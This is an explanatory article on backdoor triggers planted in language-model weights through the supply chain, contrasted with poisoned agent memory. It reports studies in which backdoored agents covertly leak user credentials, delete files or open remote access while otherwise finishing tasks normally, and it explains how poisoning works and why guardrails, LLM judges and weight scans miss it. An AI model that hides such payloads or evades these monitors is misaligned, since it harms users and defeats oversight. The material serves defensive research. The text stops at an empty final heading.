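# Dormant triggers planted in model weights through the supply chain, and why auditing an agent's memory does not find them

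## What is a dormant trigger in model weights, and how does it differ from poisoned memory?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in an AI model. The model behaves normally until a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. It then produces an output or takes an action that somebody chose in advance, called the payload. The first backdoor experiments, in 2017, used image classifiers, and experiments on language models followed within a few years. A backdoor is more dangerous when a language model runs as an agent, a program that reads files, calls tools and works through a task over many steps, because the payload can then be an action as well as text.

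A dormant rule of this kind can sit in the model's learned parameters or in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. The second case is called poisoned memory. The two may look identical from the outside, but an investigator has to look for them in different places and remove them in different ways.

### The parts of an agent

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. In a 2026 post on backdoor detection, Microsoft describes a model as weights plus the code that runs them, and treats tampering with each as a separate problem. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against malicious code, but poisoned weights contain no such code to scan for. Instead, the model has learned to behave differently when a certain phrase appears.

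Few firms train a large model from scratch. Most download a checkpoint, which is a saved file of someone else's weights, and they may add an adapter, a small extra set of weights (often a LoRA) that changes how the base model behaves. These files tend to get less scrutiny than source code. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, pointed out that software teams commonly tie every line of production code to a named developer and a review, but typically don't track the history of weight files this way.

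The rest of an agent is the harness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines it as the software layer that prepares the model's context (the text the model receives at a given step), manages sessions and memory, runs tool calls, supplies credentials and applies approval rules. Agent memory consists of records stored outside the weights, such as summaries of past jobs or a user's preferences, which the harness feeds back to the model in later sessions. Writing or deleting a record does not change the weights.

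Suppose a firm downloads a fine-tuned coding agent, a public model that a third party has trained further on programming work. The firm connects it to its own harness, tests it on a sample of old jobs, likes the results and puts it to use. For months nothing goes wrong. But whenever a particular client's name appears in something the agent reads, the agent takes a harmful action chosen by whoever planted the trigger. This could be any action the agent has permission to take.

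### From stop signs to agents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the attack with a traffic-sign detector. It read ordinary signs correctly but reported a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. With each of the three stickers they tried, the detector mislabelled more than 90% of the stickered stop signs this way. Average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tested this detector on ordinary photographs, which have no such stickers, would have accepted it.

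Gu and colleagues then retrained the backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on ones with stickers, so part of the backdoor remained after retraining.

The same worry was sharper for language models, because downloading a pre-trained model and fine-tuning it had become the normal way to work. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested whether a backdoor in the downloaded weights would survive the user's own fine-tuning. It did in a sentiment classifier, where in most settings adding a rare trigger word flipped the label of practically every negative sentence to "positive". Accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed near that of a clean model. However, the flip rate of their strongest method fell to between 50% and 63% when the user fine-tuned with a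 higher learning rate and smaller batches, and a spam filter was harder to subvert throughout.

One experiment by Kurita and colleagues closely resembles the firm's predicament. They used the names of five technology companies as triggers, and the poisoned model classified every negative sentence containing one as positive, while its accuracy on clean text was 92%. In the same year, Schuster and colleagues poisoned models that suggest code to programmers, aiming the attack at a single software project. In one case, the probability that the model's top suggestion would be an insecure encryption setting rose from 0% to 73% inside the targeted project, and the model almost never put that setting first in other projects. These models were small by present standards, and a programmer still had to accept the suggestion.

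Agents remove that last step, and they give an attacker more places to put the trigger and the harm. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) distinguished triggers in the user's request from triggers in something the environment returns, such as a page of search results in a shopping task. They also showed that the harm can occur in a middle step while the final answer stays correct. Their example is an agent that translates every text properly but always uses one tool of the attacker's choosing, so checking only the translations would not reveal the problem.

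Yang and colleagues also noticed a change in who activates the backdoor. In older attacks, the attacker usually supplied the trigger because nobody else knew it. If the trigger is a common phrase, ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing, as the firm's staff do each time they open the client's files. In BadAgent, a 2024 study that Matsuoka reviews, backdoored agents took covert actions in over 85% of triggered trials but never on clean inputs. The Sleeper Agents experiments, also from 2024, planted triggers that survived safety training.

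### The conditional policy

Gu and colleagues wrote the trigger as a function that takes an input and returns 1 if the backdoor condition holds and 0 if it does not. For a classifier that receives one image at a time, this is enough. An agent receives text from several directions, and Matsuoka's definition takes them all in. Let *s* stand for the agent's whole situation at a given step. It has four parts: the current input *x*, the environment *e* (tool descriptions, retrieved documents), the persistent memory or configuration *m*, and the state of the harness *h*. Then:

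$$
p_\theta(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\
p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0
\end{cases}
$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a system with weights *θ* takes action *a* in situation *s*, where *s* includes everything except the weights. The trigger predicate *T* is a yes-or-no test on *s*. The system follows the malicious policy when *T* returns 1 and the benign policy otherwise.

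In the firm's case, *T* returns 1 if the client's name occurs in a request, a file, or a stored note. The planter wants the payload to appear reliably when *T* = 1, the agent to stay useful when *T* = 0, and accidental activations to be rare. Concealment depends mostly on the last two aims, because a coding agent that wrote worse code for everybody would never have passed the firm's trial.

The trigger is separate from the rule that responds to it. The client's name is dangerous only if such a rule exists somewhere in the system. The name has no effect on a clean agent and belongs in the firm's files, so finding it in a log doesn't show that the agent has been compromised.

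"Somewhere in the system" is deliberately loose, because the formula describes the behaviour of the whole deployment without specifying which part produces the switch. A weight-level backdoor encodes the switch mainly in *θ*, but a poisoned record can produce the same mapping through *m*, and a malicious plugin can do so through *h*, without changing the released weights.

A conditional pattern also doesn't prove that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported tests in which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, wrote code for various imaginary customers whose identities had no bearing on the coding tasks. The model's code was vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt contained no such detail, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely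 that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that politically shaped training left it with negative associations for certain names. The effect is also much weaker than in the planted cases, because it only makes vulnerable code more likely, whereas Kurita and colleagues' company names flipped the model's label for every sentence.

### Where a dormant rule can sit

Matsuoka lists the places that can hold a dormant rule and how to reset each one. The table reorganizes that list around three remedies a firm might try.

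| Where the rule sits | Typical form | After clearing the context | After wiping the memory | After replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Altered checkpoint, adapter or merged model | Survives | Survives | Gone, if the new weights are clean and the old adapter goes too |
| Memory or retrieval store | Poisoned note, document or record of a past "success" | Survives | Gone, if the wipe covers every copy | Survives |
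| Harness and extensions | Startup prompt, skill, plugin, tool description | Survives | Survives, unless it sits in the same store | Survives |
| Package metadata | Chat template, tokenizer settings | Survives | Survives | Gone only if the templates and settings change along with the weights |
| Executable code | Model loader, installer, software dependency | Survives | Survives | Can survive on the host machine |

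Matsuoka calls an implant durable if it remains after the current context is cleared, as everything in the table does. In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and a clean model follows them. The effect normally ends with the session and becomes durable only if something copies the instructions into a place that the harness will load again, such as the memory store.

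The contrast between the first two rows matters most for the firm. Suppose its staff notice the odd behaviour, suspect that the agent learned it on the job, and wipe its memory. This stops the behaviour if the rule was in a stored record. But if the rule was in the downloaded weights, the agent will misbehave again the next time the client's name comes up, and the firm will have lost its useful records for nothing. Replacing the checkpoint instead removes the poisoned weights but leaves a poisoned record in place for the new model to read.

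Poisoned memory is no less serious than a trigger in the weights. AgentPoison, an attack that Matsuoka describes, planted malicious examples in the memory or knowledge base of three agents (for driving, question answering and healthcare) without training the model. It succeeded in more than 80% of cases on average, with poison rates below 0.1%. But each stored record is a separate item that a defender can list, trace, test and delete. MemAudit, a method for auditing agent memory, works on such records. A rule in the weights has no record of its own, because training has spread it over numbers that the model also uses for its ordinary work.

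Researchers use the word "backdoor" for both dormant triggers in weights and poisoned memory. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), for example, sorts attacks on agents into planning, memory and tool-use stages, and calls them all backdoors. In its experiments with a GPT-based model, triggers persisted most often in memory attacks (about 78%), followed by tool-use attacks (60%) and planning attacks (44%). These figures measure how often triggers persisted through an agent's workflow, and are not rates for rules hidden in weights. Matsuoka's stricter usage is more helpful. In it, a "model-weight backdoor" is a conditional policy in the parameters, and anything stored elsewhere has a name that includes its location.

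### Two other things called memory

Researchers also say that a model "memorises" its training text, meaning that it can reproduce passages of that text on request. This ability comes from the weights, so wiping an agent's stored notes does not affect it. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to leak fragments of the examples used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger.

The other sense is newer and more confusing. Some recent models have large built-in lookup tables that their designers call memory. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a design named Engram, in which the last few tokens of the text (words or pieces of words) select rows from a table of learned values. A gate then compares those values with the model's current internal state and scales them up or down before they enter the rest of the computation. The design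 is meant to look up fixed facts and phrases with little compute, so that the rest of the network doesn't have to reconstruct them.

These tables are part of the model. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they take up 203 GB of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, or 40% of the checkpoint. When Chen and colleagues set the tables to zero, the model lost 36.8 points on PopQA, a test of questions about obscure people and things. It still wrote well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts in them. Clearing an agent's notes, by contrast, leaves the model itself unchanged.

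A backdoor can also be planted in this part of a model. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states that the table entries are model parameters, unlike the external records of agent memory, and tests whether a backdoor can be confined to this part. The researchers altered 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model with a similar design. With the trigger present, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one standard test set and 64.0% in another; without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%. They changed only the small set of weights that gate and inject what the table returns, leaving the table's contents untouched. An inspector who compared the conventional backbone and every row of the table with a trusted copy would therefore find no difference.

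## How does a trigger get into the weights through tools, data and downloaded models?

Before the firm downloaded its coding agent, a developer trained the base model on text from the web, and a third party trained it further on programming work. Somebody may then have merged its weights with those of another model, or quantised them (rounded them to fewer digits so that they fit on a smaller machine). Any of these people could have planted the rule about the client's name, and so could some outsiders who never worked on the model.

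| Step | Who could plant a rule | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | Anyone who publishes online | Pages that the developer collects and keeps |
| Fine-tuning on bought or shared examples | A data vendor, or a contributor to an open dataset | A small share of the examples |
| Fine-tuning on recorded agent work | Whoever controls a page or tool that the recorded agent uses | Text that the agent reads during the recording |
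| Releasing a checkpoint | The publisher | Nothing more, since the publisher runs the training |
| Making an adapter, merge or quantised copy | The person who makes it | The original weights and somewhere to post the result |
| Editing a finished file | The publisher, someone who re-uploads it, or an intruder at the hosting service | The ability to change the file or pass off a copy |
| Retraining on the agent's own logs | Whoever can get a record into the agent's memory | A firm that trains on those logs |

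Someone who posts web text controls a tiny fraction of the training data and nothing else. The publisher of a checkpoint controls everything up to the release, but cannot choose who downloads the file or which harness they run it in.

### Text from the public web

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it taken from the web. Researchers used to measure poisoned text mainly as a percentage of this collection. By that measure, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to post more poisoned text to reach the same percentage.

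In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor by pretraining models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were generally too few. If the number needed had grown in proportion to the training data, the largest model would have needed thousands. A developer therefore can't count on a large training set to dilute the poison. The security company AISLE draws the same lesson for models that write code in its post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, citing a case in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 planted a working backdoor.

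In the pretraining experiments, the payload was random text that the model produced when the trigger phrase appeared. This is easy to measure, but it requires very little of the model, since any gibberish will do. An agent's payload has to be a valid command in a format that the harness accepts, and the agent has to issue it in the middle of a job that the poisoned documents never described. The experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach this, or that the behavior would survive the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an agent.

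Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a command that runs an attacker's code, and it did survive that later training. But their main experiments used far more poison, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection, or about 100 million tokens. With that much poison, their largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts with the more effective type of trigger. The attack still sometimes worked at a two-hundredth of that poisoning rate. So an outsider can plant an action through web text alone, but it is still uncertain how many documents it would take to make the action reliable in a much larger model.

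### Recordings of agent work

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining collections, and developers often get them from someone else. For agents, they usually consist of traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to backdoor an agent. The attacker can supply poisoned traces, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with a web page or tool that an agent uses while a developer records it. The payload always made the agent leak the user's details, or a description of the user's task, to a server the attacker chose. The researchers used two standard sets of test tasks: τ-Bench, where the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline by calling tools, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites.

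An attacker could supply traces directly by posing as a data vendor or, as ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* suggests, by contributing examples to an open dataset that developers trust. The shop agent's training set had about 4,000 clean traces. Adding 100 poisoned ones (2.5%) made the agent leak data in 97.1% of tests, but adding 80 produced a leak in only 1% of tests, and adding 40 had no effect. In the web setting, 454 poisoned samples among some 45,000 (1%) gave a leak rate of 99.1%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The study summarizes its results more cautiously, reporting a leak rate above 80% with as little as 2% of the data poisoned.

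The poisoned agents scored about as well on their proper work as agents trained on clean data, so a poisoned agent would have done just as well as a clean one in the firm's trial on old jobs. Larger models were no more resistant. With 5% of the shop data poisoned, a 3-billion-parameter model leaked in 47% of tests, and models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters leaked in more than 99%.

A developer might screen the traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe text: Granite Guardian, AprielGuard, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The first three caught less than 5% of the poisoned samples in either the web data or the shop data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 7.5% in the web data but also flagged 9.3% of the clean samples. In the shop data, it caught 7.8% and flagged 51.8% of the clean samples, because it reacted to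 the addresses and card details common in customer-service records.

The guardrails had little evidence of an attack, because the trigger looked like ordinary page text or a privacy notice and agents also send data to servers for legitimate reasons. Whether a transfer is a leak depends on what the user asked for. At a 5% poison rate in the web setting, a natural-language trigger worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length worked 8.4% of the time, so a search for odd-looking strings would miss the more effective kind.

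The researchers also asked GPT-5 models to judge the agent's actions while it worked, with very uneven results. In the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every leak with no false alarms, while the full-sized GPT-5 caught only 29% of the leaks. In the airline customer-service tasks, GPT-5 mini caught no leaks and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. A firm that relied on such a judge would have to test it on the firm's own kind of work, because good results on other tasks are very weak evidence of how well it would perform there.

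### How a web page becomes part of a model

The third attack in *Malice in Agentland* is the most relevant to agents, because the attacker never touches a dataset or a model. Boisvert and colleagues call it environment poisoning. It works like this:

1. A developer needs training examples and sends a capable "teacher" agent to browse websites or use tools, recording every step.
2. One of the pages or tools contains instructions from an attacker. On a web page, a human visitor may not be able to see them, although the agent reads them in the page's code. In the shop tests they came from a tool that appeared to log compliance information.
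3. The teacher follows the instructions and sends data out. So far this is ordinary prompt injection.
4. The recording keeps both what the teacher read and what it did. In the web experiment, one model then wrote a description of the task that the trace seemed to accomplish, and another discarded traces that made little sense. Enough of the poisoned traces passed both checks.
5. The developer fine-tunes a smaller "student" model on the traces that remain. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it does what the teacher did in the same situation, and this includes the leak.
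6. The developer puts the student to work. The original page may have disappeared by then, but the student now leaks data when it meets the same text anywhere else.

The student model leaked data in every test when 200 traces in the shop data (5%) were poisoned, and in 91.7% of tests when 1,242 traces in the web data (2.3%) were poisoned.

The trigger in these tests was the attacker's instruction itself, which even a clean model might follow, so the leaks could be ordinary prompt injection. To check, Boisvert and colleagues tested the model before fine-tuning, and the same text produced a leak in 17% of the shop tests and 41% of the web tests. Training on the traces therefore made a large difference, but it taught the student to follow a certain instruction almost every time. That is weaker than the firm's case, where a harmless name sets off the payload. Their directly poisoned traces did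 plant harmless-looking triggers, so a model can learn such a rule, but the environment experiment doesn't show that an attacker could teach one through a web page.

Screening has a better chance of working here because the instruction stays in the recording. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned web traces with no false alarms, but only 9.7% of those in the shop data. The researchers argue that even the higher rate would not have been enough. Fewer than 400 of the 1,242 poisoned web traces would have remained, still more than the 225 that had an effect when they poisoned the data directly. But that threshold comes from a different experiment with a different trigger, and leaks only began to appear at 225, so the filter might help more than the researchers suggest.

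The poisoned students also looked successful. The shop agent's task score rose from 22.6% before any fine-tuning to 43.8% after it. Most of that gain probably came from training on worked examples, as it would have with clean ones. A developer who saw the score nearly double would have had no obvious reason to re-examine the traces.

### Downloaded checkpoints

Because the firm downloaded its agent, the publisher could use as much poisoned data as it needed to plant the backdoor. Fine-tuning the downloaded model on clean data is an obvious precaution, and it sometimes weakened the backdoor in earlier studies of small models. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on heavily poisoned agents, with a poison rate of 50% for customer service and 25% for web tasks. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the leak rate was still above 90% in customer service and 100% on web tasks. The clean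 web examples came from the same source as the poisoned ones, which should have given the fine-tuning a good chance of overwriting the backdoor. A backdoor planted with less poisoned data may be easier to remove.

They then tried a defence that works on the weights, called Watch the Weights. It begins by subtracting the weights of the base model from those of the fine-tuned one:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}
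$$

From this difference it extracts a few main directions of change. It then measures how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions on normal tasks, and raises an alarm when a task falls outside the usual range. It caught every malicious case, but it also raised an alarm on 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a task was malicious. Boisvert and colleagues blame the examples that set the normal range. In the customer-service test, these were mostly general tool-use exercises, so real airline tasks looked unusual by comparison. However, the examples for the web test came from the same websites as its tasks, and its false alarm rate was even higher.

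Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues built image classifiers whose trigger worked less than 1% of the time when the user downloaded them, and more than 99% of the time after the user fine-tuned them on clean data. This held for five datasets that the attacker had not used to prepare the model. Even thorough tests of the downloaded model therefore don't cover the fine-tuned model that the customer puts into service. The figures may not carry over to language models, which work on text and have far more varied outputs than image classifiers.

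Microsoft has studied the case closest to the firm's. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also co-wrote *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well a poisoned checkpoint works. The team backdoored two open-weight Qwen models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The trigger was text in a tool's output, such as the contents of a file. The payload was a tool call that the harness would carry out like any other. One version deleted the user's working files, another leaked every command the user typed, and a third opened the machine to remote control.

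On tasks similar to those in training, the payloads worked in 86% to 100% of trials. On five open-source projects that the models had not trained on, the amount of poison mattered much more. A poison rate of 50% gave average success rates between 84% and 95%, and 25% gave between 33% and 63%. At 10% or less the attack never worked on the new projects, although the researchers tried these low rates with only one of the three payloads. (The rates compare poisoned examples with clean ones. Because the training mix also included extra harmless examples, a rate of 50% meant that a quarter of the whole mix was poisoned.)

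The training set had about 2,400 clean tasks, so a 10% rate means roughly 240 poisoned examples. Almost the same number of documents was enough to make Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, but here it did not produce one working attack on unfamiliar code. The 100 traces that corrupted the shop agent did so on tasks from the same shop. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but no fixed number of poisoned examples seems to be enough for every payload and setting. This matters most for who can mount the attack, because a contributor to somebody else's dataset is unlikely to supply a quarter of it, whereas a publisher can use any proportion.

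So much poisoned data makes the model worse at its job, which is a problem for the publisher. After the poisoned fine-tuning, the smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. Syros and colleagues then gave it a short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts ordinary coding tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that work. The score rose to 35.6%, higher than before the poisoning, and the attack success rate stayed at about 95%. Boisvert and colleagues had predicted that this kind of training would leave a backdoor in place, because it rewards finished tasks and a backdoored agent finishes its tasks. The larger model did not fully recover on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, where it ended at 47.3%, compared with 54.3% before the attack. A firm that had scores for the original model might notice a drop of that size,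 but it would have no reason to suspect a backdoor in particular.

With the smaller model, the leak payload worked 97% of the time in Claude Code, where the researchers had recorded their training traces. The same weights managed 74% in another harness, Pi, and 37% in Codex. A firm that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may therefore see much less of the problem in testing than in use. The models also tended to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted. When the researchers trained versions that didn't mention it, the success rate on new projects fell to 1% or less. A firm that kept and read its agent's reasoning would have had evidence of the trigger in these models, although a larger model might not need to write it down.

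### Adapters, copies and edited files

A model may pass through several other parties between the publisher and the firm. Matsuoka says the makers of adapters, merges and quantised copies could insert a rule, as could anyone who breaks into the service that distributes the files. The original developer has the broadest opportunity, because it controls the training, the testing and the published account of both. But even if the original is clean, a copy that someone else has altered may not be. Matsuoka lists these as possibilities and does not estimate how common any of them is.

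Some changes need no training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that turns a working agent into a sleeper by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. The technique, called Lazarus, works on a finished model without retraining, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, so an attacker needs neither a poisoned dataset nor the computing power to train on one. Microsoft had not seen anyone use it outside research, according to Kobie (2026) in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

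A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, changes if anyone alters the file, and a digital signature ties the file to whoever released it. By checking both, the firm can rule out tampering on the way from the publisher. It can't rule out that the publisher planted the rule before signing, or trained in good faith on poisoned traces. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) states more generally that such records make a supply chain more transparent but do not establish that a model behaves safely. Malicious code in a model's loader or in a bundled skill is a separate danger.

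### An agent that trains on its own records

The firm itself can also move a rule into the weights. Suppose the downloaded model was clean, but someone had planted a record in the agent's memory with an instruction to take a harmful action whenever the client's name came up. At this point, deleting the record is still enough to remove the rule.

Suppose the firm saves logs of finished jobs and, every few months, fine-tunes the agent on the successful ones. While the bad record is in place, the harness feeds it to the model and the model acts on it. The logs then contain jobs in which the client's name appears, the agent takes the harmful action, and the work gets done. The firm selects these jobs for training because they succeeded. Fine-tuning teaches the model to repeat what the logs show, which puts the rule in the weights as well as the record. If the firm later deletes the record, the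 agent can go on misbehaving, and an audit of its memory would find nothing wrong because the rule is now only in the weights.

This account is partly inference, because Boisvert and colleagues poisoned web pages and tool results but did not test stored memories. The inference is small, since a memory record reaches the model as text in its context, just as a tool result does, and training does not treat text from memory differently.

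What the model would learn probably depends on how the firm prepares its logs. If each log includes the memory record, the model may learn to follow that record's wording, much as the students learned to follow the text of the injection. That rule might have little effect once the record is gone. If the firm strips out the memory text to save space, the logs show the client's name followed by the harmful action, with nothing to explain it. The name is then the most obvious cue left for the model to learn. Such logs would be closer to the directly poisoned traces, in which harmless-looking text came just before the leak. Removing the memory text could therefore make the result worse, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of log.

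A firm might also train the agent on the memory records themselves to teach it about its clients. The evidence here comes from pretraining, where Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose usually planted it better than sample conversations that acted it out. A poisoned note that read like company documentation might work similarly, though fine-tuning on a few hundred notes is very different from pretraining on billions of words.

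Some agents improve with experience without changing their weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) used poisoned benchmarks to test coding agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions to raise their scores. When including a backdoor was optional, the agents did not build tools that added it by default. Another benchmark did lead them to adopt an unsafe way of loading settings files when a safe one would have worked. That flaw is in program code, which a developer can read and restore to an earlier version.

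The firm cannot remove the rule from the weights by deleting a line. It would have to restore a checkpoint from before the training run or retrain without the affected logs, and it can do this only if it kept the old checkpoint and a list of the logs used in each run. Logs the agent has written since then may show the same behaviour, and training on them would put the rule back.

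## What can act as a trigger, and why can testing not try them all?

If the firm began to suspect its coding agent, it would probably test the agent, but it would not know what to put in the test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities, and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In some of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger" comes before the question and the answer has been changed to agree with the user. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model normally answers Lima, but with "Quartz ledger" in front it answers Quito. It still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, the same as without the poisoning, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

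Some triggers are much easier to guess than others. A tester can try every date in the next ten years, but not every nine-word phrase, and some triggers don't depend on anything the user writes.

### What a trigger can depend on

The simplest kind of trigger is a fixed string, such as "quartz ledger". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a longer one in Gaperon-8B, an open model that switches from English to French when its input contains a particular nine-token Latin phrase. This backdoor is harmless and dates from the model's pretraining. Such a phrase almost never appears by chance, so an attacker needs a way to get it into the model's input.

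An attacker who wants ordinary users to activate the backdoor can use a combination of ordinary words as the trigger. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained three open models to look up a user's stored details and send them out whenever a question contained every word in a chosen set. The sets had one to five words, which could appear anywhere in the question, in any order. One set, aimed at people who look after Alzheimer's patients, was "memory" and "care". The backdoor activated more than 94% of the time in every configuration. Sets of two or three words activated it on 96% to 98% of the questions that contained them, and on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general questions.

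The date can be a trigger too. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that worked normally when its instructions gave a date before 2026. When the date was in 2026, it did the user's task but also sent the user's credentials to an attacker. It sent the credentials in 99.6% of triggered tests on average, and in 0.7% of tests with earlier dates. Only 0.16% of its replies mentioned the transfer. The study tested no other kind of trigger.

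A model can also estimate the date. In 2024, Price and colleagues trained models with backdoors that activated on news headlines published after the models' training data ended. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, such a backdoor would appeal to an attacker because developers mostly train and evaluate models on data about past events, which would leave it inactive.

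In other cases the trigger is in something a tool returns. *BadAgent* (2024) calls this a passive attack, and *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the user's instruction doesn't contain the trigger. The firm's case is a passive attack whenever the client's name is in a file that the agent opens. *BadAgent* got its high success rates with no more than 500 poisoned examples.

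Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), researchers at the software security company JFrog, made the deployment setting the trigger in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. Their model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, responds to evidence that it can run shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. Given that evidence, it uses its first turn to read a secret (a fake one in the experiment) and send it out, and then it answers the user. In plain chat it only answers. The attacker doesn't have to predict what a customer will write, because anyone who runs the model as an agent with a shell activates the backdoor on first use.

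A trigger can also be a writing style or a person under discussion. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) included both kinds in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models. Matsuoka adds conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation.

### How many candidates there are

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a tester can try 1,000 candidate triggers a second. A one-token trigger would take at most 50 seconds to find. Each extra token multiplies the number of candidates by 50,000, so for three tokens there are

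$$
50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}
$$

candidates, which would take about 4,000 years. The numbers are smaller for sets of words that can come in any order, because each combination counts only once. If the tester can narrow the words down to 10,000 terms from the customer's field, the numbers of pairs and triples are

$$
\binom{10{,}000}{2} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{7}
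\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\binom{10{,}000}{3} \approx 1.67 \times 10^{11}.
$$

| Candidate triggers | Number | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every date in ten years | 3,650 | 4 seconds |
| One token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| Two tokens in order | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 years |
| Nine tokens in order | 2 × 10⁴² | 6 × 10³¹ years |
| Two of 10,000 terms, any order | 50 million | 14 hours |
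| Three of 10,000 terms, any order | 167 billion | 5 years |
| Five of 10,000 terms, any order | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 26 million years |

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) proposed triggers made of several tokens because they turn the defender's search into an "exponential explosion problem".

Hughes and colleagues ran the one-token search on about 24,000 tokens plus the real trigger. They tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, or some 3.6 million prompts per search. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the conditions were favourable, since the researchers had included the trigger in the list and knew what harmful behaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger belonged. False hits were also common. In one model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random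 candidates caused harmful prompts to be labelled safe, so the trigger's first place there meant very little.

Brute-force search is impractical for longer triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) call searching the whole vocabulary of many modern models computationally infeasible. Their scanner instead reconstructs triggers from text the model has memorised.

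Word sets may be easier to search than the table suggests. If the words can appear anywhere in a prompt, a tester can put many of them into the same prompt. Splitting the 10,000 terms into 100 groups of 100 and testing every two groups together would cover all 50 million pairs in 4,950 prompts. Testing every three groups together would cover all the triples in 161,700 prompts. But Zhang and Pei trained and tested their models on natural questions, and such a model might not respond to a list of 200 words.

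The number of possible triggers is finite, because a model reads a limited number of tokens at a time, and whatever the harness supplies (the date, the list of tools, stored notes, the contents of a file) reaches the model as part of that text. But even with a limit of 1,000 tokens, far below what current agents use, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts, so no computer could ever try more than a negligible fraction of them.

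Agents are also much slower to test than 1,000 a second. Suppose the firm ran 1,000 old jobs with each of 50 client names, on 12 different dates and with 5 different sets of tools. At ten minutes each, those 3 million runs would take 57 years on one machine, or about three weeks on 1,000 machines. The firm would catch the rule about the client if the client's name was one of the 50, but it would have tried almost no other phrases.

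### What a clean test run proves

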